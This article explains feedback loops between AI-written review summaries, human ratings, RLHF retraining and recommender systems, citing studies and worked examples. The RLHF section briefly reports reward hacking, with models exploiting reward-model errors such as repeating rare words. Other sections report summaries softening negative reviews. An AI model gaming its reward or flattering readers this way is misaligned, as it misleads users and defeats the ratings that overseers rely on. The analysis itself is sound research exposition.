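# Feedback loops between model-written summaries, human ratings and the shared pool of knowledge

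## How the loop works

Many websites that collect customer reviews now display a short summary above them, written by a language model. Tripadvisor, for example, told the British consumer organisation Which? (2026) that it updates each hotel's summary monthly from the previous 12 months of reviews. A guest who reads in May that a hotel is "spotless" may stay there in June and post a review in July. The model then uses that review when it writes the August summary, so the May summary can slightly influence the August one.

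Such a summary can be badly wrong. At the Riu Palace Santa Maria in Cape Verde, Tripadvisor's summary described the cleanliness as "spotless", while Which? found 102 mentions of food poisoning in March 2026. Tripadvisor rejected the investigation's premise and said that it suppresses summaries where travellers warn of serious incidents such as a death or a sexual assault. Which? compared summaries with reviews but did not investigate how the word "spotless" got into the summary. Earlier summaries may have softened later reviews, or the model may have written an overly positive summary on its first attempt, with no loop involved.

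The loop has four steps: a model writes text, people rate it, the system learns from the ratings, and the result enters the pool. A rating is any judgement of an output that the system records and uses, such as a star, a thumb, a "helpful" vote or a choice between two answers. The pool is the store of text (reviews, notes, documents, training data) that the system uses to make its next outputs. Chatbots learn from their users' thumbs up and down in this way, and *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar loop for the fact-checking notes on the social network X.

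### Writing and rating

A model-written summary can distort its sources before anyone has rated it. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the Tripadvisor summaries of 905 American hotels with the 96,630 reviews beneath them, using a program that scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with poor ratings and for hotels with few reviews, which travellers know least about. The summaries also varied less than the reviews, which made the hotels look more alike than they were. Juanjo Rodriguez of the hotel-data company Lighthouse complained of this sameness to the trade publication PhocusWire, calling the summaries "interchangeable almost".

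Quan and Shen suspect that models trained to be helpful and safe fall back on pleasant phrasing when the reviews contain little information, though one snapshot of one site is not enough to establish whether they do. A tilt like this becomes a loop only if the later steps carry it forward. Otherwise, it could stay the same size.

The second step is where the summary can colour the rating. Someone who has read "spotless" may fail to notice a dirty bathroom, or may notice it perfectly well and still write a gentler review. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, treat effects like these as separate loops, because one changes the person and the other changes only the record that the person leaves. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, use the name conformity bias for the pull of other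 people's opinions: a user who meant to give a low score sees a row of high ones and decides not to be so harsh. (A guest's stars judge the hotel, strictly speaking, and not the summary. They reach the next summary all the same, through the review that comes with them.)

People can also rate only what the system shows them, which causes a distortion called exposure bias. If an item has no ratings, people may not have wanted it, or they may not have seen it. If a site generates five candidate summaries and displays one, the other four get no ratings, no matter how good they are. Lenders have the same problem, because they find out whether people repay only if they lend to them.

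### Learning from ratings

The third step can be as simple as a person reading complaints. PhocusWire reports that Booking.com staff adjust the summary algorithm when "not helpful" feedback rises. In larger systems, software does most of this work.

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as films, products, posts or hotels, to show each user. It predicts what each user would like next from what people clicked, bought or rated in the past, and shows the items with the highest predictions. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which users produce data, the data train a model, and the model's recommendations shape what the users do next. A recommender need not write anything, but its rating and learning steps are similar enough to those of the summary loop that research on recommenders is relevant to summaries too.

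Language models commonly learn from ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's requests. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a new output. The reward model gives each text a single score, and training raises the score for answers people chose and lowers it for those they rejected. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them without a person needing to read them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

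A group of raters stands in for the eventual users, and the reward model stands in for the raters. Lambert notes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the finished chatbot serves people. Long, confident answers may score well without being more helpful. Some models have learned to repeat rare words because the reward model's training accidentally gave those words high scores.

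If a model is trained hard enough to raise its score, the quality of its answers improves at first and then falls, even as the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, because an over-optimised model also scores better on new examples. Quality falls because the score measures it imperfectly.

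Developers restrain the process with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. During training, the software compares how likely the model now is to produce a given text with how likely the starting model was to produce it. The more the new model favours text that the starting model would hardly ever have written, the more the software subtracts from the score. Developers do this because a model that pursues the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

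The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, which may be wrong. If the original model already wrote summaries that were too cheerful, staying close to it will keep them cheerful. The penalty also does little to discourage small changes, and replacing "several guests fell ill" with "a few guests had concerns about the food" may count as a small change even though it matters a lot to somebody choosing a hotel. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward is a learned approximation. A stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation but sometimes requires longer training.

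### Storing the result

A hotel summary can influence the next one without being added to the reviews, because people who read it may write reviews that reflect it. Other systems put approved text into the pool directly, as a note to reuse or as training data for a later model. Either way, the model-written text may displace other text. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries raised purchase rates and shifted users from reading detailed reviews to looking at more hotels. Tripadvisor told Which? that its tools had not hidden or suppressed any reviews, but even if so, fewer people may still scroll down to them. Fewer people may also write them. *The Effect of Review Summary*, by Cheng, Gao and colleagues, reports that after Tripadvisor introduced summaries, reviews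 became scarcer, more favourable and more like the summary.

Some loops retrain a model, and others only select or store text. A site that keeps only the summary with the most "helpful" votes changes what people see without changing the model. In *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026), Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues describe FLARE, a loop they built at Intel that stores corrections users write in ordinary words. If the system names Joe Biden as president of the United States and a user objects that it is Donald Trump, a language model rewrites the objection as a statement that makes sense on its own, adds the year 2025, and stores it with the question. When someone later asks a similar question, the program retrieves the statement and gives it to the model along with the usual documents. It passes comments about style to the model as instructions.

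*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which the model writes advice for itself in files. After each critique it records what to improve next time, and when two critiques conflict it follows the newer one. In one instance it replaced "avoid experimental language" with "embrace lexical anarchy".

Loops like these store each change in a file that people can read, so somebody can delete an entry if it is wrong. Retraining spreads the effect of a rating through the whole model, including to questions that nobody rated, and leaves no single entry to remove. However, no KL penalty limits changes to a text file, so a mistaken correction can reach the model at full strength the next time the question comes up. FLARE merges conflicting entries and filters out feedback it cannot use, but it tells the model to write a statement that is accurate "based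 on the provided feedback", which comes close to assuming the user is right.

Pagan and colleagues apply the term "feedback loop" to training data only when the system's decisions affect which data it receives. Retraining a model every month therefore does not create a loop if the model's outputs had no part in producing or selecting the new text.

### Drift and improvement

A loop of this kind can improve a system. Pelc and colleagues tested theirs on 30 questions about events of 2024 and 2025, and a language model scored the answers on a five-point scale. The average score rose from 3.06 without the stored feedback to 3.91 with it. The test was small, and its questions covered the same topics as the feedback. But the model used reference answers for scoring, so the gain is not just a matter of users liking the new answers more.

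Drift occurs when outputs move toward what raters approve of without a matching gain in accuracy or usefulness. Nobody can distinguish it from improvement by ratings alone. Suppose the share of readers who mark a site's summaries "helpful" climbs from 60 to 75 per cent in a year. The summaries may have become more accurate, or they may have become shorter and more positive, which readers enjoy. The people who disliked them may have stopped voting, or a year of reading them may have shaped readers' idea of how a summary should sound. Any of these could produce the same rise, so the rise by itself is no better evidence of drift than of progress.

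To tell the two apart, someone has to check the outputs against something that the raters' approval did not shape. For a hotel, that might be a hygiene inspection or a careful reader's tally of what a full set of reviews contains. The result may be mixed, because summaries can become easier to read and less truthful in the same month.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, depending on which part of a system they affect. Li and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle" on X, but warn that polished, misleading notes could win approval if helpfulness ratings don't reflect accuracy.

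### What would count as evidence

The claim that a system drifts because of its loop combines several claims, and each needs its own test. To test whether summaries change ratings, a researcher would randomly assign people to see or not see a hotel's summary, then have both groups rate that hotel. Comparing hotels that have summaries with hotels that lack them is a poor substitute, because Tripadvisor chose which hotels got one, and the two sets of hotels may have differed from the start.

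To test whether ratings change the model, researchers can train two copies of it on different ratings and ask both the same questions. If the answers diverge, the ratings had an effect, but only a separate measure of accuracy can show whether that effect was drift. To test whether the system's output changes the shared pool of knowledge, researchers can compare the text that accumulates where the output is displayed with the text that accumulates where it is not.

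Even if all these tests succeeded in different places, no one would have observed a complete loop. An experiment can show that a summary sways its readers while nobody outside the company knows whether those readers' votes are used to train a model. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, found only a handful of studies that go beyond the one-way influence of recommenders on users. They list what a proper record would contain for each turn of the loop: what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the operator retrained the model on those reactions. The data that researchers get usually cover only the users' choices and omit even how often the platform retrains.

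*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) also calls for measurements at every retraining. It notes that experiments on live platforms are difficult because the treatment and control groups are hard to isolate from each other. On a hotel site, for example, they read each other's reviews. Platforms own most of the data and rarely publish them. Pedreschi and colleagues observe that the few studies of the whole cycle have used real data only to check theoretical models of it.

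## What mathematical models of the loop predict

Much of what researchers know about the loop's long-run behaviour comes from mathematical models. They write a rule for each step and calculate where the system ends up if every step follows its rule. They assume that ratings change the language model and that its outputs enter the pool. Most of these mathematical models leave out any effect of the outputs on the raters.

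*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analysed a loop of this kind with image generators in mind, but the same mathematics applies to summaries. The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, which developers can then use to train another generator.

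### Choosing and retraining

The analysis needs a rule for how people choose, and it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Each output x has a score r(x), which stands for how much raters like it. Shown outputs A and B, a rater picks A with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

When two candidates have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. With more than two candidates, each one's chance of being chosen is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

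Suppose a site's model writes hotel summaries in two styles, agreeable and plain. Raters shown one of each pick the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time, so its score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model starts out using each style half the time. In every round it writes many pairs of summaries, raters choose one from each pair, and the next model learns to reproduce the chosen summaries in exactly the same proportions.

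Call the agreeable share p. Both summaries in a pair are agreeable with probability p², and then an agreeable one is bound to win. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the agreeable one wins 60 per cent of the time. The share in the next round is therefore

p′ = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p².

Starting from 0.50, the agreeable style's share rises to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 over the first three rounds, and reaches about 0.89 after ten. Raters still prefer that style 60 per cent of the time, but each round applies this preference to a mixture in which earlier rounds have already raised the style's share.

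The gain in each round is 0.2p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a two-way mixture, a measure of its variety. Each gain in approval therefore reduces the variety that later gains depend on. Raters have something to decide only when a pair is mixed, and mixed pairs fall from half of all pairs at the start to about a fifth after ten rounds. The gain falls from five percentage points in the first round to about two in the tenth.

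Ferbach and colleagues prove the general version. With K candidates per choice, the average of e^r, where r is a text's score, rises in every round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest value that e^r can take. The average keeps rising until the variance reaches zero. The model then produces only the highest-scoring texts, in their original proportions to one another. If ten phrasings tied for most popular, all ten would survive, and anything even slightly less popular would disappear. The loop can't introduce a sentence that the starting model would never have written, because it only changes the proportions of what the model can already produce.

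The equation has no term for accuracy. If raters preferred accurate summaries to inaccurate ones 60 per cent of the time, the same curve would describe a steadily improving system. Whether the narrowing counts as drift depends on what the raters know and like, and a little outside information can reverse the trend. If the plain summary is the accurate one, and one rater in five checks the reviews and therefore chooses it, the agreeable summary wins only 48 per cent of mixed pairs (0.8 × 0.6) and its share shrinks. With one checker in six its share would hold steady, and with fewer it would grow.

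Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Instead of human ratings, they used a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an aeroplane. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and the choice rule kept 2,500 of them for retraining. Aeroplanes came to dominate the images. In another run, more relevant to an ordinary website, the score was the classifier's confidence, whatever the category. This score was not designed to favour any category, but the categories' shares still grew steadily more unequal because the classifier was surer about some categories than others. Similarly, raters who prefer confident summaries might reduce the share of summaries that report mixed evidence.

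### Adding fresh text

Suppose now that a fifth of each round's training text is fresh, meaning that the system's own outputs had no influence on it, and that this text is evenly split between the two styles. The rule becomes

p′ = 0.8(1.2p − 0.2p²) + 0.2 × 0.5.

The share now stops rising at about 0.68, where the increase caused by the raters equals the decrease caused by the fresh text. It falls to the same level if it starts at 0.95. It settles at 0.55 if half the text is fresh, and at 0.89 if a twentieth is fresh.

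A site might also keep all its old training text. Suppose the pool begins with one evenly split batch, each round adds an equal-sized batch of chosen summaries, and the model retrains on everything. The agreeable share still approaches 100 per cent, but it takes tens of thousands of rounds to reach 89 per cent, which the original loop reaches in ten.

| Agreeable share after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Long run |
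|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest chosen outputs only | 55% | 60% | 65% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% fresh text in each round | 54% | 57% | 60% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| All earlier text kept | 53% | 54% | 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |

The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that each model learns only from the latest chosen outputs, which few real systems are likely to do. But fresh text helps less if the summaries have influenced the people who write it. If guests have absorbed the tone of the summaries and 70 per cent of their new reviews are agreeable, the 20 per cent mixture settles at 0.82 instead of 0.68.

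Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in general, the model stays within a fixed distance of its source of fresh data if chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training text, where K is the number of candidates raters choose from. The limit is half for two candidates and a quarter for four, as on Midjourney. It is conservative, since the worked example settles even though 80 per cent of its text comes from the loop. In Ferbach and colleagues' photograph experiment, a training mix of two-thirds real images kept the ten categories roughly equal, while the average score rose a little and then levelled off.

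These predictions assume that the raters are sincere. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examined the case where some raters choose maliciously and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model.

### The KL penalty over many rounds

RLHF looks quite different from retraining on chosen outputs, but the arithmetic turns out to be nearly the same. Training with a KL penalty seeks the policy (the model's probabilities for each possible text) with the highest value of

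average score − β × KL distance from the reference model,

where β sets how strong the penalty is. This problem has an exact solution:

new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here old(y) is the reference model's probability of writing text y, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The quantity to be maximised can be rearranged as β log Z minus β times the KL distance between the policy in question and the one in the formula. Z does not depend on the policy in question, and the distance is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are identical, so the formula gives the policy that maximises the quantity.

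The formula is easiest to read as odds, because Z cancels when two styles are compared. It multiplies the odds of agreeable against plain by exp(score gap/β). In the example the gap is ln 1.5, so with β = 1 the odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and the agreeable share rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

The effect of further training depends on the reference model. If the developers train again a month later and measure the penalty from last month's model, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 again, to 2.25. After ten rounds they are about 58 to 1, a share of 98 per cent. Each round makes a modest change and carries a modest penalty, which does not count the changes made in earlier rounds. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) formally describes this accumulation for a method that uses each improved model as the next reference.

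If the original model is kept as a fixed reference and the scores do not change, the best policy is the same every month, and the agreeable share stays at 60 per cent however often the developers retrain. If they collect new ratings from readers who have got used to agreeable summaries, the gap may widen, and the best policy will then change too.

Ferbach and colleagues show that when raters choose among a very large number of candidates, retraining on their choices also multiplies the odds by a constant, and t rounds of it give the same result as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining are therefore equivalent to one round of RLHF with a tenth of the penalty. Thumbs-up ratings can have the same effect. If readers approve 60 per cent of agreeable summaries and 40 per cent of plain ones, and the site retrains on the approved summaries, the odds of an agreeable summary rise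 by a factor of 1.5 each time.

Developers still have reasons to move the reference, since a strong penalty tied to the initial model can slow learning, as *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference in each iteration with keeping the original one and weakening the penalty to β/i in iteration i. Both methods lead to the same policy in theory, but the resets worked better in practice. The paper attributes this to the resets keeping the model close to the region where it had been doing well.

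The method in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) is a compromise that ties each update partly to the initial model and partly to the latest one. If it were applied to the two styles with a fifth of the weight on the initial model and β = 1, the agreeable share would rise to about 88 per cent and stay there, compared with 60 per cent under a fixed reference. Even a permanent tie to the initial model therefore allows a good deal of accumulation if the tie is loose.

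### Raters who disagree or change their minds

A 60 per cent preference for the agreeable style could mean that every rater leans slightly toward it, or that 60 per cent of raters always choose it and 40 per cent never do. When each choice is between two summaries, the equation is the same in both cases, and the plain style dies out even if 40 per cent of raters firmly prefer it.

When raters disagree about style, showing each of them more summaries brings the mix of styles closer to their preferences. If each rater sees three summaries, the agreeable share settles at 80 per cent. With four it settles at 68 per cent, and with very many at 60 per cent, which matches the share of raters who prefer that style. Raters in the minority can sustain the plain style only if they are shown a plain summary, and a larger selection makes that more likely. If all raters share the same mild preference,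 however, a larger selection only makes the preferred style take over faster.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that, with two groups of raters and many candidates, the model settles into a stable mixture in which each group's favourites have a share close to that group's share of the choices. The result requires the two groups to want clearly different things. If each group's choices also give some support to the other's favourites, the mixture can differ considerably from the raters' proportions.

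A site's owner usually filters outputs too. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues model the owner and the public as selecting in turn, each with separate preferences. If the two agree completely, variety disappears quickly. If they agree in part, only the texts that both rank highest survive. If their favourites have nothing in common, the owner decides what kind of text remains and the public chooses among texts of that kind. This last result depends on how the two selections enter the training data. If both acted at full strength on the same text in every round, each choosing from many candidates, each would multiply a text's odds of selection, and the order would not matter.

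All of these models hold preferences fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead shift the raters' taste slightly toward the average of the model's current output after each round. The outcome then depends on the starting point. If raters start out indifferent between two styles and come to like whichever they see more often, an exact 50–50 split persists, but at 51–49 whichever style leads gains ground until it is the only one left. Wei and colleagues prove that when a model trains only on its chosen outputs, any single output can take over in this way, given a large enough lead in both the model and the raters' taste.

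The experiments are less informative than the theorem. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 went from producing about 10 per cent aeroplanes to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and when the simulated raters initially preferred cats, it shifted to cats instead. But the raters preferred a single class from the start, and their preferences changed by only 1 per cent in each round, so fixed preferences would have produced much the same result.

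With enough fresh data, every starting point leads to the same result, but it is hard to say how much is enough. The proof holds only when more than five-sixths of the training data is fresh, even if raters are almost indifferent. With raters as decisive as those in the experiments, it holds only when the model's own outputs make up less than one ten-billionth of the data. Wei and colleagues describe the constants behind these figures as worst-case, and their runs with 90 per cent real images stayed close to an even mix whatever the raters' initial taste.

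### Several models in one loop

So far each model has learned only from its own output and fresh data. In practice, developers often train one model on another's output, and text that one system posts online can end up in the training data of the next. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) analyses two models that learn from a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's, with people selecting some of those outputs.

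When a single model learns from its own outputs, more human selection raises the score that the raters care about. With two models it may not. Suppose that the raters of a summariser favour summaries that are a little more accurate and a good deal shorter. The summariser improves at first. A second model learns from the short summaries, loses detail, and produces text that goes back into the summariser's training data. If selection adds one point of accuracy and removes two points of detail, and each lost point of detail eventually costs 0.9 points of accuracy, the summariser finishes 0.8 points less accurate than it began. (These numbers are invented, but the algebra is that of the paper.)

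Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of such a reversal with a text model and an image model. The two influence each other so strongly that repeated retraining would move them away from the balance point, so the example is a weak illustration of a long-run effect. Their simulations are better evidence. The researchers trained two image generators on CIFAR-10 pictures, one with a formula that rewarded warm colours and the other with one that rewarded cool colours. Half of each model's training data was real and half was selected output. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's 8,000 training images. When no more than 30 per cent of the warm model's generated data came from the other model, the extra selection raised its warm-colour score. In the setting with a larger share, the same addition lowered the score.

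The researchers chose directly opposite preferences as a stress test. Raters on two hotel sites would probably agree on much more. Still, the experiment shows that more human selection is not always better once models share data, even when judged only by the raters' own approval. Zhang and colleagues also prove that two models stabilize together if each receives enough real data in every round.

In another test, one copy of a small language model learned to summarise long articles and a second copy learned to paraphrase short texts, and each trained only on material from the other. Each copy's scores on its own task barely changed, but its scores on the other's kind of text improved, so the usual test for each would not have detected the change. A company that checks its summariser only on its standard set of articles could overlook this kind of influence.

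### Predictions that change their own data

These loops are a special case of performative prediction, in which people act on a model's predictions and their actions produce the data for the next model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) takes the term from work that Perdomo and three colleagues published the same year. The problem is much older, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that a forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy and so turn out wrong. Other scholars replied that forecasters can allow for a forecast's effect and still be right, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

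Suppose that guests would give a hotel three stars if they saw no predicted rating, and that a displayed prediction pulls their ratings halfway toward it. A site that displays five stars will collect ratings of four. After retraining on those ratings, it will display four and collect 3.5, and after a few more rounds it will be back near three. If guests instead copied the displayed rating exactly, retraining would never change it, whatever it was. Convergence theorems in this field generally require the data to respond weakly enough to a change in the model, as they do in the first case but not in the second.

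When retraining no longer changes a model, the model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A summariser that writes and learns from only agreeable text fits its data perfectly, so retraining doesn't change it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that stable models can perform much worse than a model chosen with its own influence in mind. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, however strongly predictions affect outcomes, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. The five-star display, for example, predicts the ratings without error but gives a traveller no information about the hotel.

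Some predictions make themselves less likely to come true. A traffic forecast can prevent the jam it predicted by leading drivers to take other routes. Similarly, a summary that warns of street noise may attract guests who don't mind noise, and their reviews will mention it less. The next summary might then drop the warning, and light sleepers would return and complain. In a loop like this, summaries alternate between including the warning and leaving it out, and no single style takes over.

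Brown and colleagues extend the theory to people whose response depends on their present state as well as on the current model. For example, guests who have read cheerful summaries for a year may keep writing cheerful reviews for some time after the site corrects its model. Text collected in the first month after a correction could therefore still reflect the old model's influence.

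## Recommender systems: simulations and platform data

Recommender systems offer the longest record of software learning from reactions that it helped to produce. Netflix has been refining its recommender for about twenty years. Recommenders learn largely from clicks, plays and purchases, which serve as implicit ratings. Researchers have simulated this loop many times and usually found that people end up consuming more of the same things. Experiments on real platforms have given more mixed results, and some of the largest recent ones suggest the opposite.

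### Exposure and popularity

A missing click may not mean dislike, because the user may never have seen the item. This problem is called exposure bias. Many recommenders treat missing clicks as dislike because their data, clicks and purchases, show only what people want and not what they dislike. If a site never shows a small guesthouse on its first page, the guesthouse gets few clicks, the next model counts this as low demand, and the guesthouse stays off the first page.

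Popularity bias is the tendency of a recommender to suggest popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. Chen and colleagues attribute it to training on data in which a few items get most of the clicks, which leads the model to score those items too high and the rest too low. If a hotel gets 10 per cent of a city's bookings but 30 per cent of the recommendations, its share of bookings will probably grow, and the next model will learn from the larger share.

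Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, put this growth into a formula. Let the system's record hold D ratings, and let the average recommended item be more popular than the average item in the record by an amount g. If users add K recommended items to the record, its average popularity rises by

gK / (D + K).

The rise is small when the record is large. The MovieLens dataset they used has 1,000,209 film ratings from 6,040 users, so if every user added one film, the record's average popularity would move about 0.6 per cent of the way towards that of the recommendations. But it would keep rising as long as the recommendations were more popular than the record. The formula assumes they always are, but in practice that depends on the algorithm.

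### Simulated users who grow alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a hundred users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. At each step, a user chose one item based on how much she expected to like it and its place in the recommended list. She would choose the tenth item over the first only if she expected to like it more than six times as much.

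Four of the algorithms were versions of common methods. They ranked items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by the choices of the user's friends, or by matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and looks for good matches. Chaney and colleagues compared these with a random order and with an ideal recommender that knew exactly how much each user would benefit from each item. To measure homogenisation, they took pairs of similar users and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one had consumed. People with similar tastes should like similar things, so some overlap is healthy, and the researchers counted only the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

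Training each algorithm once raised the overlap slightly, and then it returned to the ideal level. Retraining at every step pushed the overlap above the ideal for all four algorithms, and it kept growing without a matching gain for the users. Users paired at random also grew more alike, most of all under the popularity ranking.

Users who became most like their nearest neighbour generally fell furthest short of the value they could have had. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose the most, because a short list of numbers describes them badly. However, the simulation may exaggerate the harm. Its users already knew, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value before choosing it, so they had little to learn from the recommendations and could easily be distracted by them.

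Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from real MovieLens ratings. In each round, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked from the lists, and their picks were added to the data. All three algorithms recommended increasingly popular films and a shrinking share of the catalogue. Women had supplied about a quarter of the original ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in women's records moved toward the starting mix of the whole, mostly male population. It also moved further from its own starting point than the mix in men's records did.

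These simulated users picked films by their position in the list, regardless of their tastes, so their records were bound to grow more like the lists. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the records changed, not the underlying tastes. But a recommender has only the records to work from, so its later recommendations might suit these women less well.

Retraining also makes new algorithms harder to test. Developers often test a new recommender against records of past behaviour, and Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours algorithms similar to the one people were using at the time.

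### Interests that run to extremes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let the tastes themselves change. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and ask what happens to it if the system keeps showing the item. In the simplest version,

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b.

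If k is positive, each showing magnifies the interest, which grows without limit in either a positive or a negative direction. If k is slightly negative, the interest settles at a fixed value wherever it starts. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, that value is 2. A traveller who tires a little of beach hotels each time she sees one has a slightly negative k, so no recommender can drive her interest to an extreme.

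Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result when chance plays a part. Interest rises or falls without limit if, above some level, it tends to rise by at least a fixed average amount with each showing and, below some level, it tends to fall by at least that amount. They call these conditions mild, but the proof does not show whether people's interests meet them. If they do, the recommender affects only how fast interest rises or falls.

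One simulation compared how quickly different recommendation algorithms narrowed the items shown and the user's interests. It showed one simulated user five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. A click raised the user's interest in some items and lowered it in others. Under every algorithm except random choice, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

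A recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than algorithms that had to learn from clicks. Adding a small random error to that information sped up the drift further, because some errors led the recommender to items with even stronger reinforcement. Larger errors slowed the drift.

A growing stock of items helped because the system had less need to show the same item repeatedly. One learning algorithm, which tried every new item before returning to old ones, largely stopped the runaway even when new items arrived at a declining rate. Another, which explored less, needed new items to arrive at a steady rate. The recommenders with perfect knowledge went to extremes however fast the stock grew, because they kept recommending the same favourites.

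### Why the algorithm matters

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, compared seven recommendation algorithms on the same shoppers. They used the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories to simulate two years of shopping, regularly retraining the algorithms. An adoption rate set how often shoppers followed a recommendation, from never to always. Otherwise, shoppers chose from a mix of generally popular products, their own past favourites and a few unfamiliar ones.

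The average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by as much as 110 per cent as adoption of an algorithm called LightGCN increased, but fell by as much as 33 per cent with another, NeuMF. LightGCN passes information along a network that links shoppers to products, and Barlacchi and colleagues think this amplifies the influence of products with many links. It recommended only the 20 most popular products when shoppers always followed its advice. NeuMF, a neural network that matches shoppers with products, raised sales across the whole range.

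NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven algorithms. For 67 per cent of shoppers, its ten suggestions included at least one product they later bought, compared with 60 per cent for LightGCN. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, but they studied one person whose interests grew with exposure. When many people share a system, accurate suggestions can depend on distinguishing between them. However, accuracy does not reliably predict whether an algorithm will make shoppers less alike, because one of the least accurate, which suggests products often bought with the shopper's earlier purchases, also made them slightly less alike.

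The same algorithm can also have different effects on different sites. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, ran eight algorithms on data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. Three of them more than doubled the overlap among Amazon shoppers. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15 per cent, probably because 366 listeners were choosing among 9,254 artists and had little in common to begin with.

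### What happened on real platforms

The largest recent experiment found that better recommendations spread viewing more evenly across titles. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, followed 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements shifted viewing from the most popular 5 per cent of titles toward moderately popular ones, while titles in the bottom half gained almost nothing. A standard index of concentration, the sum of every title's squared share of plays, fell by 1.2 per cent. Subscribers also watched 1.2 per cent more distinct titles on average.

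Aridor and five colleagues, all six of whom worked at Netflix, attribute this to weaker popularity bias. A recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to predict who would like a less popular title, and a better recommender needs less data to make that prediction. That fits the results, but the experiment compared a good recommender with a version at most two months older, so it doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender.

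Another Netflix team, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), came closer to that question in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* by fitting a statistical model to the choices of two million subscribers. They estimate that recommending titles by popularity alone would cut viewing by 12 per cent, and that returning to the algorithm of ten years earlier would cut it by 4 per cent. Either change would also make viewing much less varied. Recommending titles at random would cut viewing by 16 per cent and add hardly any variety. These are predictions about recommenders that Netflix did not run. In a separate randomised test, however, the model predicted fairly well which titles viewers would switch to.

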